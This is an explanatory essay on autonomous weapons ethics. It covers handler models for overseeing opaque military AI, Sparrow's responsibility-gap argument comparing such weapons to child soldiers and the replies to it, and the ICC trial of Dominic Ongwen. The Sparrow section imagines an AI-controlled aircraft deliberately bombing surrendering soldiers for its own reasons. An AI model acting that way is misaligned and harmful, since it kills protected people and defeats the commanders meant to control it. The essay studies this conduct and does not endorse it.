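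The argument for continual training seems right, though the reason is different for most current machines. Software frozen before deployment does not forget as dogs do, but it still needs regular testing because the enemy changes its vehicles and tactics.

The dolphins are weaker evidence about control over killing. Roff notes that the Navy does not arm them and that people make the important decisions. If a dolphin marks a rock as a mine, a diver loses a morning checking it. The drug dog's alert in *Florida v. Harris* likewise only justified searching a vehicle. Roff admits that the line between a commander's decision to send an autonomous weapon and the weapon's own selection of a target is unclear, and that the second can make the first almost irrelevant. The marine mammals show that a military can trust an animal out of sight if its mistakes do little harm.

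### A specialist who knows the system

*Trust but Verify* (2018), by Roff and the philosopher David Danks, makes more practical use of animal teams. It distinguishes two kinds of trust. One is the expectation that something will behave as it has before, which is all the trust a soldier needs in a rifle. The other depends on knowing why someone acts, and soldiers need it in one another because no training covers every situation they will meet.

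An autonomous weapon adapts to new circumstances, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do. It also lacks the human beliefs and desires that would help a soldier predict its actions. In the lecture slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks draw the paradoxical conclusion that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for machines of the near future.

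They suggest three remedies, and think armies may need all of them. The first is a specialist soldier who knows a given system and acts as its liaison with the rest of the unit, as a handler does for a dog. The second is to train the machine with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The third is to change how armies develop and buy such weapons so that everyone understands them. The liaison is the cheapest. An infantryman who knows nothing about dogs can walk behind one that is sniffing for bombs because he trusts its handler, and a liaison could help soldiers trust a robot in the same way.

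### Wood's handler model

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops this idea into a full account of how soldiers should work with AI. Nathan Wood, who also co-wrote the objection to the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, is mainly concerned with opaque systems, whose workings nobody can fully follow. Such systems adapt to their surroundings on incomplete information, so some of their behavior will always be surprising. Wood therefore thinks it is risky, and perhaps negligent, to use one as if it were a hammer. He compares it instead to a dog, which may still do something its handler did not want even after training has made it very reliable. Wood considers child soldiers a worse comparison, partly because they are less predictable than a weapon is legally allowed to be.

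Wood argues, contrary to a common assumption, that soldiers can trust a system they cannot see into, since we trust other people without seeing into their minds. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found that people who talk about trust may mean that someone is capable, reliable, ethical or sincere. An opaque weapon can show the first three qualities through its record if it does its task, keeps doing it in varied conditions, and holds fire when a target is unclear or civilians are near. Wood doubts that a machine could be sincere. Reliability and ethics can conflict, since a weapon that hits every enemy vehicle regardless of who is beside it strikes more reliably than one that often holds back, but is less ethical.

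On this view, familiarity builds trust. Pet owners often trust their dog more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why it behaves that way. A tank commander may sense that something is wrong with the vehicle before being able to say what it is. Wood admits that familiarity alone does not make people good at predicting what an animal will do, so handlers also need some technical knowledge.

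Handlers have to be involved before an AI system is finished. They should know what data engineers trained it on, what mistakes it made and how the engineers corrected them, and they should try hard to trick or break it themselves. Wood compares buying a finished system to buying a trained dog, which will not fully listen to a stranger. In the field, the handler judges whether the conditions suit the system, treats any new environment as risky, and refuses to use the system if an attack would probably be unlawful, even when an officer has ordered the mission. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find faults and has a say in any retraining.

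Software that explains its decisions could help such a handler, but Wood does not think it can replace familiarity. A wrong explanation may damage trust more than no explanation, and a plausible one may lead a handler to ignore a justified bad feeling.

Wood also thinks the model helps close the responsibility gap. Dog handlers are responsible for their dogs' mistakes because they should allow for mistakes when deciding to take off the muzzle, and the same would be true of an AI system's handler. This is convincing if the handler ignored a warning sign or released the system somewhere it had never worked before. It is less convincing if a well-tested system fails in familiar conditions, because punishing the handler might then be unfair even though the handler was appointed to be responsible.

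Chen (2023), in *Non-human Combatants under International Humanitarian Law*, also takes the rules for dog teams as a model for autonomous weapons, but wants to avoid making scapegoats of operators who had no control over a weapon's design, programming or deployment. Wood's handlers are in a better position because they help with the training and can refuse to use the system. In practice, they can refuse only in an army where a sergeant can say no to a colonel, and Cardona did not refuse even a soldier who had no role in interrogations.

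### Does the pairing matter?

Experiments on whether human–animal teams are a good model for human–robot teams are hard to find. Cohen, Grimm and colleagues (2025) write in *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* that people increasingly use human–animal teams as a metaphor for human–robot teams, but they propose a framework for designing mixed teams and do not test any teams.

*You Are Not My Handler!* offers some evidence on how dogs respond to a change of handler. It tested nine detection dogs with two handlers. The dogs found significantly more of their targets with the first handler and were distracted less often. Three did not work for the second at all. When a dog signalled a find, it was right 81 per cent of the time with the first handler and 54 per cent with the second, but with so few dogs that difference could be chance. The study also used only two handlers, so it can't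 separate the effect of a dog's familiarity with a handler from the effect of the handler's skill.

One handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* said that a gun fires the same for whoever holds it, but a dog does not give its best to a stranger.

Most machines are more like the gun in this respect. An operator can get to know a robot, but the robot usually has no bond with the operator, so an army has less reason to keep a particular pair together. Cohen and colleagues note that airport dog handlers often work only with specific dogs, while X-ray operators rotate among machines of a kind they know. For machines, Wood's argument supports thorough training on a type of system more than a lasting partnership with a single machine.

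Familiarity can also mislead handlers. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* warns that handlers may unintentionally prompt a dog to signal a find. A robot that does not read its operator's body language avoids that error, but an operator who has worked with it for a year may still explain away a strange result. Wood's advice that handlers try to break their own systems is a good precaution, and regular tests by outsiders would also help.

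### Many machines, overnight updates and lost contact

The handler model fits best when a trained operator works for months with a reusable machine, such as a ground robot. It fits a single-use munition less well, although crews can still get to know the type through tests and practice firings.

The Air Force's limit of two dogs per handler suggests that one soldier may struggle to control a swarm. Warren and Hillas cite a research project that envisages at least six machines per person. The limit applies only partly to machines, because a handler has to get to know each dog separately, whereas someone who knows one copy of a program largely knows them all. But a handler's attention is still limited. A dog handler must watch a chase and be ready to call it off, and nobody can do that for six attacks in different places at once. One person might manage six machines that are searching a field,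 but should probably let only one attack at a time.

Wood concludes that networked systems need much closer ties to their handlers than dogs do, because copies of a system share its faults. One bad attack may be reason enough to ground the whole fleet.

A software update can change the machine's behaviour overnight, as if someone had swapped the dog for another that looked the same. The handler's months of experience might then be misleading. A dog team has to certify again whenever its handler changes, and an army could likewise require a new test whenever the software changes, letting handlers keep the old version until the new one passes. Britain's defence rules on AI already require continuous assessment over a system's life, according to *Principles into Practice*, a set of teaching cards on military ethics. Such checks are harder if the software belongs to a company that updates it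 on its own schedule.

Finally, the machine may be out of reach. A dog handler can shout "OUT" and run after the dog, but a drone can't receive a command to stop if the enemy is jamming radio signals. The Navy lets its dolphins work out of sight, but only on tasks in which a mistake seldom hurts anyone. If a commander sends an armed machine beyond contact, the commander has to control it before launch, by restricting where it may go, how long it may search and what it may attack.

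## Robert Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons with child soldiers

A commander who sets careless limits for a machine beyond radio contact is to blame for the harm that follows. But Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that once a machine really chooses its own targets, nobody is responsible for the people it kills, and an army should therefore not use it. He compared such machines with child soldiers to explain how nobody could be responsible.

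The paper grew out of work on robot pets such as Sony's Aibo. Sparrow (2010) told an interviewer that while reading about robotics he noticed how much of the research had military funding, and came to worry that armed robots would leave no one responsible for particular deaths. The US Army was then planning a "robot army" for 2012, which never arrived. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) call Sparrow's argument the most important one against autonomous weapons and note that Human Rights Watch credited it in 2012.

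### The surrendering column

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. He rules out faulty sensors and confused orders. The AI attacked deliberately, for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners, the effect on other enemy troops, or revenge for robots lost earlier in the battle. Sparrow adds in a footnote that this does not require a machine with feelings. If its designers told it to preserve friendly forces and damage enemy morale, its calculations could lead to the same attack. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is an AI.

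Sparrow's answer has four premises:

1. An army may use a weapon only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If something acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does.
3. Weapons with advanced AI will act autonomously, so their programmers and commanders will not be responsible for the deaths.
4. The machine will not be responsible either, because nobody can punish it.

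It follows that armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the demand for a responsible person partly as a matter of respect. He argues that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives have a right to know who killed them and why. His practical reason is that courts cannot deter war crimes if they can never find a defendant. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons with which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

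Sparrow uses "autonomously" in a much stronger sense than the Pentagon does. For him, an autonomous agent acts on ends of its own, and a fully autonomous one has also chosen them. He has in mind machines with something like beliefs, desires and values, which they revise as they learn. A missile that steers itself does not qualify, and he says such missiles raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

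Programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer takes on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither foresaw nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

An artillery officer accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible when they do. Sparrow agrees that officers should be responsible in this way for weapons that are merely unreliable. However, the main appeal of a smart weapon is that it picks targets well by itself. If the officer's orders influence the machine's choice without determining it, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish the officer for that choice.

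Human approval of every attack would avoid the difficulty. The colonel who managed the Army's robot project assured Sparrow by email that it would always be required. Sparrow doubted that this would last, because machines react faster than people, enemies can jam the radio link, and once one country drops human approval, others will want to follow. He also noted that approval may not be enough if the person giving it relies on an AI's assessment of the situation. Researchers were working on a cockpit display in which a computer would mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the computer is wrong, it is not clear that the pilot is responsible for shooting down a friend, so the argument is also relevant to systems that only advise.

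The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that locking it up, docking its pay, giving it electric shocks or scrapping it would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that moved us. If we punished it and later found that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this condition. If one did, it would be a person in the moral sense, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. Armies want robots so that they can fight without losing soldiers, and a robot that could deserve punishment would defeat that purpose.

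### Between a weapon and an adult

Sparrow's conclusion sounds contradictory at first, because the machine has enough autonomy that its commander is not responsible for its actions, but not enough to be responsible itself. He offers child soldiers as evidence that this is possible. A ten-year-old soldier decides where to go and whom to shoot, so the officer who sent him does not control what he does. But the child does not fully grasp the moral meaning of killing, so he cannot understand why anyone would punish him for it. Sparrow infers that nobody is responsible for the civilians the child kills, and says this makes child armies, such as those in Angola and Liberia, especially terrifying.

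Sparrow generalises from child soldiers to a region of partial autonomy with fuzzy edges. It lies between things such as shells, whose effects are entirely the responsibility of whoever fired them, and adults, who answer for themselves and have moral claims on others. He says that people usually try to treat everything in the region as either a tool or an adult, and that children show this does not always work. He expects AI weapons to move from the status of shells into this region, but finds it hard to imagine them reaching the status of adults.

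Sparrow's comparison depends on the child's ability to do otherwise, however unlikely that is, and not on unpredictability. He says a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. In a note, he says that the lack of responsibility is far from the only thing wrong with using children in war, and is not even the main one.

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 described learning machines whose behaviour neither manufacturers nor operators could fully predict. Matthias's gap arises from this unpredictability, whereas Sparrow's arises because the machine acts on its own reasons. According to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided the gap into four. Roughly, these are a culpability gap, where nobody may deserve blame; a moral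 accountability gap, where nobody may be able to explain the harm to the people it affects; a public accountability gap, where officials may be unable to answer to the public; and an active responsibility gap, where the people involved may not see that preventing harm is their job. Some replies to Sparrow close one of these gaps but leave another open.

### The adults who send the child

Simpson and Müller accept that a child's act can leave a gap in moral responsibility. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered the British toddler James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody bears full moral responsibility for it. But Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers create such a gap. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda, among them Dominic Ongwen, who later stood trial for crimes he committed as a commander.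 Kony and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings the children carried out.

Kony is clearly responsible for his child soldiers' atrocities because he wanted them, but Simpson and Müller hold that people with decent aims can be responsible too. Someone who lets a learner driver go out alone is negligent and responsible if she crashes. Likewise, adults who arm a child are responsible for what the child does with the gun, and officers who deploy a machine that is not quite competent are responsible for its killings.

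When a killer does not understand what he is doing, as with a child soldier, responsibility seems to go back to whoever sent him. This is a serious problem for Sparrow. Criminal law has long treated an adult who sends a small child to steal as the thief. If an adult private murders a prisoner against orders, his commander may be blameless, but that is because the private understood what he was doing and is himself guilty.

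Negligence does not cover every case, though. We blame the person who lent the learner the car because it was wrong to let her drive alone. If the same reasoning makes a commander responsible for a machine's killings, then it was wrong to deploy the machine, which is Sparrow's conclusion reached by a different argument. But suppose tests had shown that the machine was better than trained soldiers at recognising surrender. Deploying it would not be negligent, and if it bombed the column anyway, the comparison with the learner driver would not show that anyone was to blame.

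*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies more simply that the commander had control and could foresee the harm, since the commander could have left the machine off and knew that an autonomous system might make mistakes. But drivers also know that cars kill people, and we do not blame a careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a bus. Similarly, a commander can know that some mistake will eventually happen without being at fault for the particular mistake that does.

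In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman bases the commander's responsibility on the nature of armies. Soldiers fight for the ends of their political community, so on Sparrow's strict definition no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war. Responsibility is therefore always shared between those who kill and those who direct them. Schieman's main example is Private Steven Green, whose unit went to Iraq in 2005. Green and other soldiers planned and carried out the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer al-Janabi, and Green shot her parents and her six-year-old sister.

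Green had needed a criminal record waiver to enlist. Before the murders he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he listed killing them as his only interest on a mental health screening form. Green was guilty, but Schieman also blames the leaders who kept sending him out when they had every reason to know that he would not distinguish civilians from fighters. Schieman thinks Green was, in that respect, not entirely unlike a weapon that is very capable and morally blind.

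The legal doctrine of command responsibility is similar: commanders are criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to stop his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. Schieman concludes from the case that commanders are responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew.

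Schieman cites the US Navy's Captor as a precedent for machines. Captor was a mine from the late 1970s that waited underwater until it detected the sound of a submarine and then launched a torpedo at it. The mine could make mistakes, and the sailors who laid it and their commanders were responsible for putting it where it was least likely to hit civilian ships.

Green's officers had plenty of warning. The harder case is a commander who trained with the machine, set sensible limits and saw no sign of trouble. Under the 1977 protocol, superiors are liable if they knew that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a crime, or had information from which they should have concluded this. This commander had no such knowledge or information. Schieman admits that machines which seem morally competent but aren't may be the worst case for commanders, but thinks that humans will still bear the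 responsibility. Sparrow objects that this is unfair, and Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness". Commanders do face stricter demands than most civilians, but this commander has done nothing wrong, and punishing such people is the injustice that Sparrow predicted.

### Deaths that nobody deserves blame for

Simpson and Müller also reply that some wrongful deaths without a culprit are acceptable. They start with the example of a bridge, which an engineer has to build to a required standard of reliability that they call its tolerance level. If she puts too much sand in the concrete and the bridge collapses, she is to blame. If it collapses because a driver takes a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if the bridge is sound and a once-in-300-years flood knocks it down, nobody is to blame, because there were better uses for the money needed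 to make it stronger.

For some products, a single failure does not show that the product is worse than it should be. Suppose regulators allow a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in a thousand. If one patient hallucinates, the company may owe him compensation, but it does not deserve blame.

Simpson and Müller want governments to set a standard of this kind for autonomous weapons. Engineers would be to blame if their machines fell short of it, commanders if they used machines outside the approved conditions, and governments if they failed to regulate. Nobody would be to blame for the remaining wrongful deaths. Their hypothetical example is a standard that tolerates attacks on one civilian for every hundred combatants. They also require that the machines put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

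It is not obvious why those civilians should accept any risk for the sake of the other side's soldiers. Simpson and Müller answer with an example. In a population of 20 million, each person has a one in 500,000 chance of dying, or 40 expected deaths. One policy would cut that to 11, but only by raising the risk fivefold for a million people, which is unfair to them. Another would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for everyone else, leaving ten deaths. The benefits are unequal, but nobody is worse off. They think autonomous weapons could be like the second policy, with soldiers facing no risk and enemy civilians facing less than they would from human troops.

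The comparison holds only if the army would have fought the same war without machines. If a government starts more wars because machines make them safer, some civilians in those wars would otherwise have lived in peace, and the machines have made them worse off. Simpson and Müller also call it a deep and difficult question whether machines are likely to be the safer option, though they expect some will be.

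The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* contains a good test of Simpson and Müller's view. It describes a battalion so well trained that it meets both conditions. If one of its soldiers commits a war crime, we still want to know whether he deserves blame, and we can't learn that from the battalion's excellent record. But we ask because a soldier can deserve blame. If a machine cannot, the only question left is whether the army should have used it. The test does show that a tolerance level is a poor fit for Sparrow's example of the surrendering column, because his AI knew that the men were surrendering, while a failing bridge has no knowledge of what it does. For a machine like Sparrow's, Simpson and Müller have to rely on their comparison with negligent adults.

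The philosopher John Danaher has argued that responsibility gaps can be desirable because they relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. In war, the people doing the killing would get this relief, and their enemies have little reason to welcome it.

### Finding someone to punish

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument, including the comparison with children, and reject some simple solutions to the problem he raises. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed software that would show commanders, before they deployed a robot, what they would be responsible for. Champagne and Tonkens think this works only for machines whose choices people have already restricted, while Sparrow is concerned with machines that are not restricted in this way. They also think reprogramming a machine after a massacre is not enough,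 because it may prevent another massacre but doesn't make anyone responsible for the first.

Champagne and Tonkens's solution is for a general or the president to volunteer, before an army uses autonomous weapons, to publicly accept the blame and the praise for whatever the weapons do. They call this a "blank check". A ship's captain already takes the blame for officers' conduct as part of the job, even when nobody can trace that conduct to anything the captain did. Nobody has to accept this responsibility, but if no one does, the army should not use the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse using them even if someone does.

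The proposal's main strength is that whoever signs has a strong reason to insist on thorough testing. Consent also removes much of the unfairness that worried Sparrow, but it does not put the signer at fault. A man who agrees in advance to go to prison for his brother's crimes may have no complaint when he is punished, but he did not commit them. Champagne and Tonkens foresee this objection and reply that blame does not have to depend on who caused the harm. That is easier to accept for paying compensation or resigning than for guilt. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, a blank check helps with public accountability and leaves the culpability gap open. Sparrow also thinks the relatives should learn both who will answer for the deaths and why the machine killed, and under a blank check they learn only the first.

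The essay in The Gradient instead makes a case for punishing the robot. A robot that works among people has to learn from their criticism, so engineers will want it to have an internal state that registers when it has done wrong and how badly, and changes its later behaviour. The author calls this "machine guilt" and supposes it need not hurt. Blame exists partly to get wrongdoers to recognise what they did and change, so a robot with machine guilt could deserve blame within its own line of work. People could then disable or destroy it to express condemnation. The author concedes that this is not strictly punishment, because it does not harm the robot, but sees that as an advantage. A robot that feels no pain is not a moral patient, so an army could send it to war without risking anyone who matters morally, and Sparrow's paradox would not arise.

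People might find holding a robot responsible less absurd than it sounds. In one experiment, a robot called Robovie wrongly told people that they had not found enough objects to win a game, and 65 per cent of them held it at least partly accountable. None of them said the same of a vending machine. But annoyance over a game is weak evidence of what a bereaved family would accept.

Machine guilt is a sensible way to correct a machine, but it does less for the victims. The author replies that we should distrust a victim's wish to see the culprit suffer, even when the culprit is human, which is a respectable view of punishment. But Sparrow also wanted someone to take responsibility for the deaths, and nobody does that when a robot revises its own settings. The author thinks an army would take responsibility by building its robots responsibly and punishing them when they do wrong, but that makes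 the people who build and deploy the robots responsible after all.

### Whether machines have reached the middle region

Wood, who prefers the handler model, raises two objections. The first is that using children in war is so wrong, morally and legally, that mentioning it taints the discussion of machines. This is fair, and Sparrow's note about the main wrong suggests that he was aware of the problem. The second is that children are too unpredictable to stand in for lawful weapons. This does not apply to Sparrow's argument, because the child assassin in his example is more reliable than a bomb.

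Wood's view that machines only execute processes is a stronger objection. If that is true, no machine has entered the middle region, and people are responsible for what machines do much as they are for what an artillery shell does. In another article, Wood argues that soldiers can remain clearly responsible even for weapons that attack without any human oversight, as long as they set the limits and permitted targets in advance.

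Sparrow is cautious about how far machines have come. In a September 2026 interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, he discussed a Russian drone that had reportedly killed three civilians in Ukraine. He was not sure that it was fully autonomous, because people had chosen the kind of target and where to send the drone. He pointed out that the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until an air defence radar is switched on and then crashes into it, has long had a similar ability. He finds it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and easier to see something wrong with a system like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets. He says armies will hand more and more decisions about targets to machines unless people join together to stop it.

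This fits what Sparrow wrote in 2007, when he put the weapons of the day in the same class as artillery. Simpson and Müller suggest that the dividing line is whether a system can choose its own ends. A drone that looks for one kind of target cannot do this. A language model that receives a broad task and sets its own intermediate goals is harder to classify, because it chooses some of its goals but not the task.

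### The premise that carries the conclusion

Sparrow's argument depends most on the premise that a machine's choices take responsibility away from the people who sent it. Without that premise, commanders are responsible for the deaths a weapon causes when it works as they intended, and if they have tested it properly, those will be nearly all the deaths it causes. A few wrongful deaths may remain that no careful person could have prevented, but Sparrow accepts that war involves some of those. He rejects only weapons with which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible, and it is typically impossible only if the machine's autonomy clears its commander of every killing, lawful or not.

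Sparrow used child soldiers to support this premise, but the comparison counts against it. Few people think that adults who arm children escape responsibility just because the children make some of the choices. The comparison does support a more modest claim, that a being can choose a target without being able to answer for the choice. It is therefore a good reason not to blame a machine, even one that can explain what it did.

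Sparrow could insist instead that someone must be responsible for every wrongful death, however rare, but that standard would also rule out human soldiers. A soldier may kill a prisoner during a psychotic episode that nobody could have foreseen, and we do not conclude that armies should stop using soldiers.

Some of his other claims still hold. The relatives of the dead have a right to an explanation, which an army can give only if it can reconstruct why the machine attacked. Punishing an officer who took every reasonable care is unfair, so an army that insists on punishing someone after every disaster will sometimes wrong its own people. If engineers ever built a machine that could deserve punishment, sending it to be destroyed would need the same justification as sending a soldier to die.

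Sparrow's point about respect also holds up. Elke Schwarz wrote in September 2026, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs), that nobody has yet closed the responsibility gap in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously, because attention keeps going to legal compliance. Schwarz sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those subjected to force count as humans and not as data points. This view is close to Sparrow's remark about vermin, and it does not depend on whether a machine's autonomy absolves its commander.

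Sparrow later made respect the centre of his case against autonomous weapons. In *Robots and Respect* (2016) he concluded that the grounds for calling them evil in themselves were weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, though still strong enough to justify a ban. A reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the difference in respect between these weapons and accepted ones illusory. The reply has a point, at least about artillery, because a crew that fires at a map reference may know no more about the people it kills than someone who launches an autonomous weapon. If that ignorance is disrespectful, the objection also applies to much of ordinary warfare.

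## The trial of Dominic Ongwen, a child soldier who became a commander

Sparrow used a ten-year-old soldier as an example of someone who can choose to kill but cannot be held responsible for it. Some child soldiers stay into adulthood with the army that took them. Dominic Ongwen was about nine when the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), Joseph Kony's rebel group in northern Uganda, abducted him. In his mid-twenties he was sending fighters to attack camps full of civilians. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and crimes against humanity, had to decide how much his childhood mattered.

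### From abduction to command

The LRA may have abducted as many as 25,000 children, according to UN News' *Former LRA leader, ex-child soldier, sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2021). The ICC's *Sentence* (2021) describes Ongwen's abduction and training, mostly from the testimony of people who knew him. LRA fighters seized him in 1987 on his way to primary school, along with a boy called Joe Kakanyero. They performed a ceremony on the boys with shea butter, which frightened them. A few days later the fighters began teaching the boys to march, dodge bullets and assemble a gun, and beat them during the training. Kakanyero saw the fighters kill a captive who had tried to escape, and they told the boys to take it as a lesson. Ongwen told the court that the fighters also made him kill people and eat beans mixed with the victims' blood, and that he collapsed.

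Ongwen was at first too young for battle, so he worked as a commander's servant. A man who trained him remembered that he could not yet cross rivers alone or walk as far as the adults. Around 1991 another captive told him that his parents were dead, and he cried. In 1996, at about 18, he became a cadet officer. The trainer said he was promoted for his experience, but also "so that he can be encouraged to stay in the bush". That August he abducted one of the women who later testified at his trial, raped her the same day and made her his so-called wife. By July 2002 he was a major in charge of a battalion, and he went on to command a brigade.

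### The two defences

The charges covered July 2002 to December 2005. Many concerned attacks on Pajule, Odek, Lukodi and Abok, four camps where the government had moved civilians from the countryside. The attackers killed more than 130 people. For the last three attacks, Ongwen chose the fighters, gave them instructions and reported the results by radio. The prosecutors also charged him with sexual slavery, forced marriage, forced pregnancy and conscripting children under fifteen. Some of the boys his units abducted became his bodyguards.

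The ICC issued warrants for Ongwen, Kony and three others in 2005. Ongwen surrendered in January 2015, and his trial opened almost two years later. His lawyers raised two defences that the court had never ruled on.

The first defence was mental disease. *Ongwen at the International Criminal Court*, from the American Society of International Law, quotes the rule, which requires the disease to destroy a person's capacity to appreciate that the conduct is unlawful, or to control it. Two defence psychiatrists diagnosed severe depression, post-traumatic stress and a dissociative disorder. The judges did not rely on their evidence because they had both treated and assessed Ongwen, had depended heavily on interviews with him and had not properly checked whether he was faking. Three other experts found no mental disease at the time of the crimes. Neither the men who fought beside him nor the women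 he held captive described any symptoms, and the judges thought his careful planning of complex attacks was incompatible with such a disorder.

The second defence was duress. *The Defence of Duress* (Lubaale, 2025) lists three elements: a threat of imminent death or serious harm, a necessary and reasonable response to it, and no intention to cause greater harm than the harm avoided. Ongwen's lawyers argued that Kony would have had him killed for disobedience. But the judges found that he had not faced death or serious injury when he disobeyed Kony, and that he could realistically have left, according to the judgment quoted in The Elephant's *Dominic Ongwen* (2021). Other senior commanders left. The Independent (Uganda) reported that the judges found he had been promoted because, in Kony's words, "he was performing very well". His lawyers also said he feared Kony's spiritual powers, such as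 mind-reading. The judges found that new captives often believed in these powers but experienced fighters mostly did not.

The ICC convicted Ongwen of 61 crimes in February 2021, and its Appeals Chamber unanimously upheld the verdict in December 2022. The Appeals Chamber held that duress requires a threat that is real and present when the crime takes place, so fear left over from childhood does not qualify.

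The court had strong evidence for rejecting duress, since Ongwen had defied Kony and survived. Its ruling on mental disease is less clear. Kenny (2024), in *Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen*, points out that the judges never explained how a destroyed capacity differs from an impaired one. Either defence clears the accused completely if it succeeds. The Conversation's *Dominic Ongwen* therefore argues for adding partial defences, which would reduce a person's guilt without removing it. Currently, damage that falls short of a full defence can count only at sentencing.

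### A third off the sentence

Lawyers for the 4,095 victims taking part in the trial asked for life imprisonment, and the prosecutors asked for at least 20 years. The defence asked for Ongwen's release for time served, or ten years at most, and said he would undergo the reconciliation rituals of his people, the Acholi. The judges could not make the rituals part of the sentence because the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lists the only penalties they may impose.

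The prosecutors suggested taking roughly a third off his sentence because of his childhood, and the judges agreed. A third off the ordinary maximum of 30 years leaves 20, the longest sentence he received for any single crime. For all 61 crimes together, they gave him 25 years. They wrote that life imprisonment would "surely be in order" for the crimes alone, but they wanted him to have a real prospect of rebuilding his life. One of the three judges would have given him 30 years, according to JURIST's *ICC sentences former rebel commander to 25 years in prison* (2021).

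The judges repeatedly stressed that Ongwen committed the crimes as a "fully responsible adult". They cited the psychiatrist Catherine Abbo, a prosecution expert, who found that he had matured "against all odds" and attributed this to his good early childhood. They also observed that very few abducted children rose through the LRA as he did. This comparison is weak evidence that he could have chosen differently, because the others may have had less aptitude for fighting, or commanders who took less interest in them. The fact that other officers of his rank left the LRA is better evidence.

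Kenny points out that the judges did not say whether they reduced Ongwen's sentence simply because he had suffered as a child, or because the suffering had helped to cause his crimes. The first reason implies that the world owes him some leniency for what others did to him, while the second implies that he is less to blame, which is hard to reconcile with calling him fully responsible. Judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, who dissented when the Appeals Chamber upheld the sentence, leaned towards the second reason. She thought the trial judges should consider how his upbringing had affected his brain and moral values, and wrote that his condition as a victim did not end when he turned 18. She also thought they had counted the number of victims twice in 20 of the individual sentences.

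Ongwen has been serving his sentence in Norway since December 2023, according to the ICC's *Questions and Answers on the Reparations order in the Ongwen case* (2024). The court can consider early release once he has served two thirds of it, in 2031.

In February 2024 the judges set the reparations Ongwen owes his victims at €52,429,000, and the Appeals Chamber rejected his challenge in April 2025. UBC's *Ongwen Case* (2025) reports that the money is for group rehabilitation programmes, community memorial measures and a symbolic €750 for each eligible victim. The victims include the children he conscripted, regardless of what they did as fighters. Ongwen does not have the money, so payment depends on a trust fund financed mainly by government donations.

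### Degrees of responsibility

International law sets different ages for different purposes. The 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions prohibit recruiting children under 15 or letting them fight. A 2000 treaty bars states from conscripting anyone under 18 and armed groups from recruiting them, but still lets states accept volunteers from 16. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to conscript or enlist children under 15, or to use them to take an active part in fighting. Enlisting includes accepting volunteers, so a recruiter cannot use a child's consent as a defence.

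The ICC has no jurisdiction over anyone for acts committed before the age of 18, so it could not have tried Ongwen for anything he did in roughly his first nine years with the LRA. This rule limits only the ICC and does not mean that every 17-year-old is innocent. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, which the United Nations and Sierra Leone set up after that country's civil war, could try people for acts committed from the age of 15, but its prosecutor chose not to prosecute children.

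No court has judged what Ongwen did as a boy, so his conviction leaves open whether child soldiers are responsible for what they do. It does count against the idea that a childhood spent as a soldier permanently removes responsibility. The idea that responsibility begins all at once at 18 also looks artificial in his case, because the judges found that he had adapted early to the LRA's violent methods and that commanders already valued him as a fighter at about 18.

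A fixed age is still easy to apply, protects children from vengeful courts, and directs prosecutors towards the recruiters. An article in E-International Relations objects that the standard of 18 depends on a fairly modern, Western idea of childhood as a separate period of innocence and education. That objection is stronger against the choice of 18 than against having a limit, since no society holds a six-year-old responsible for a killing.

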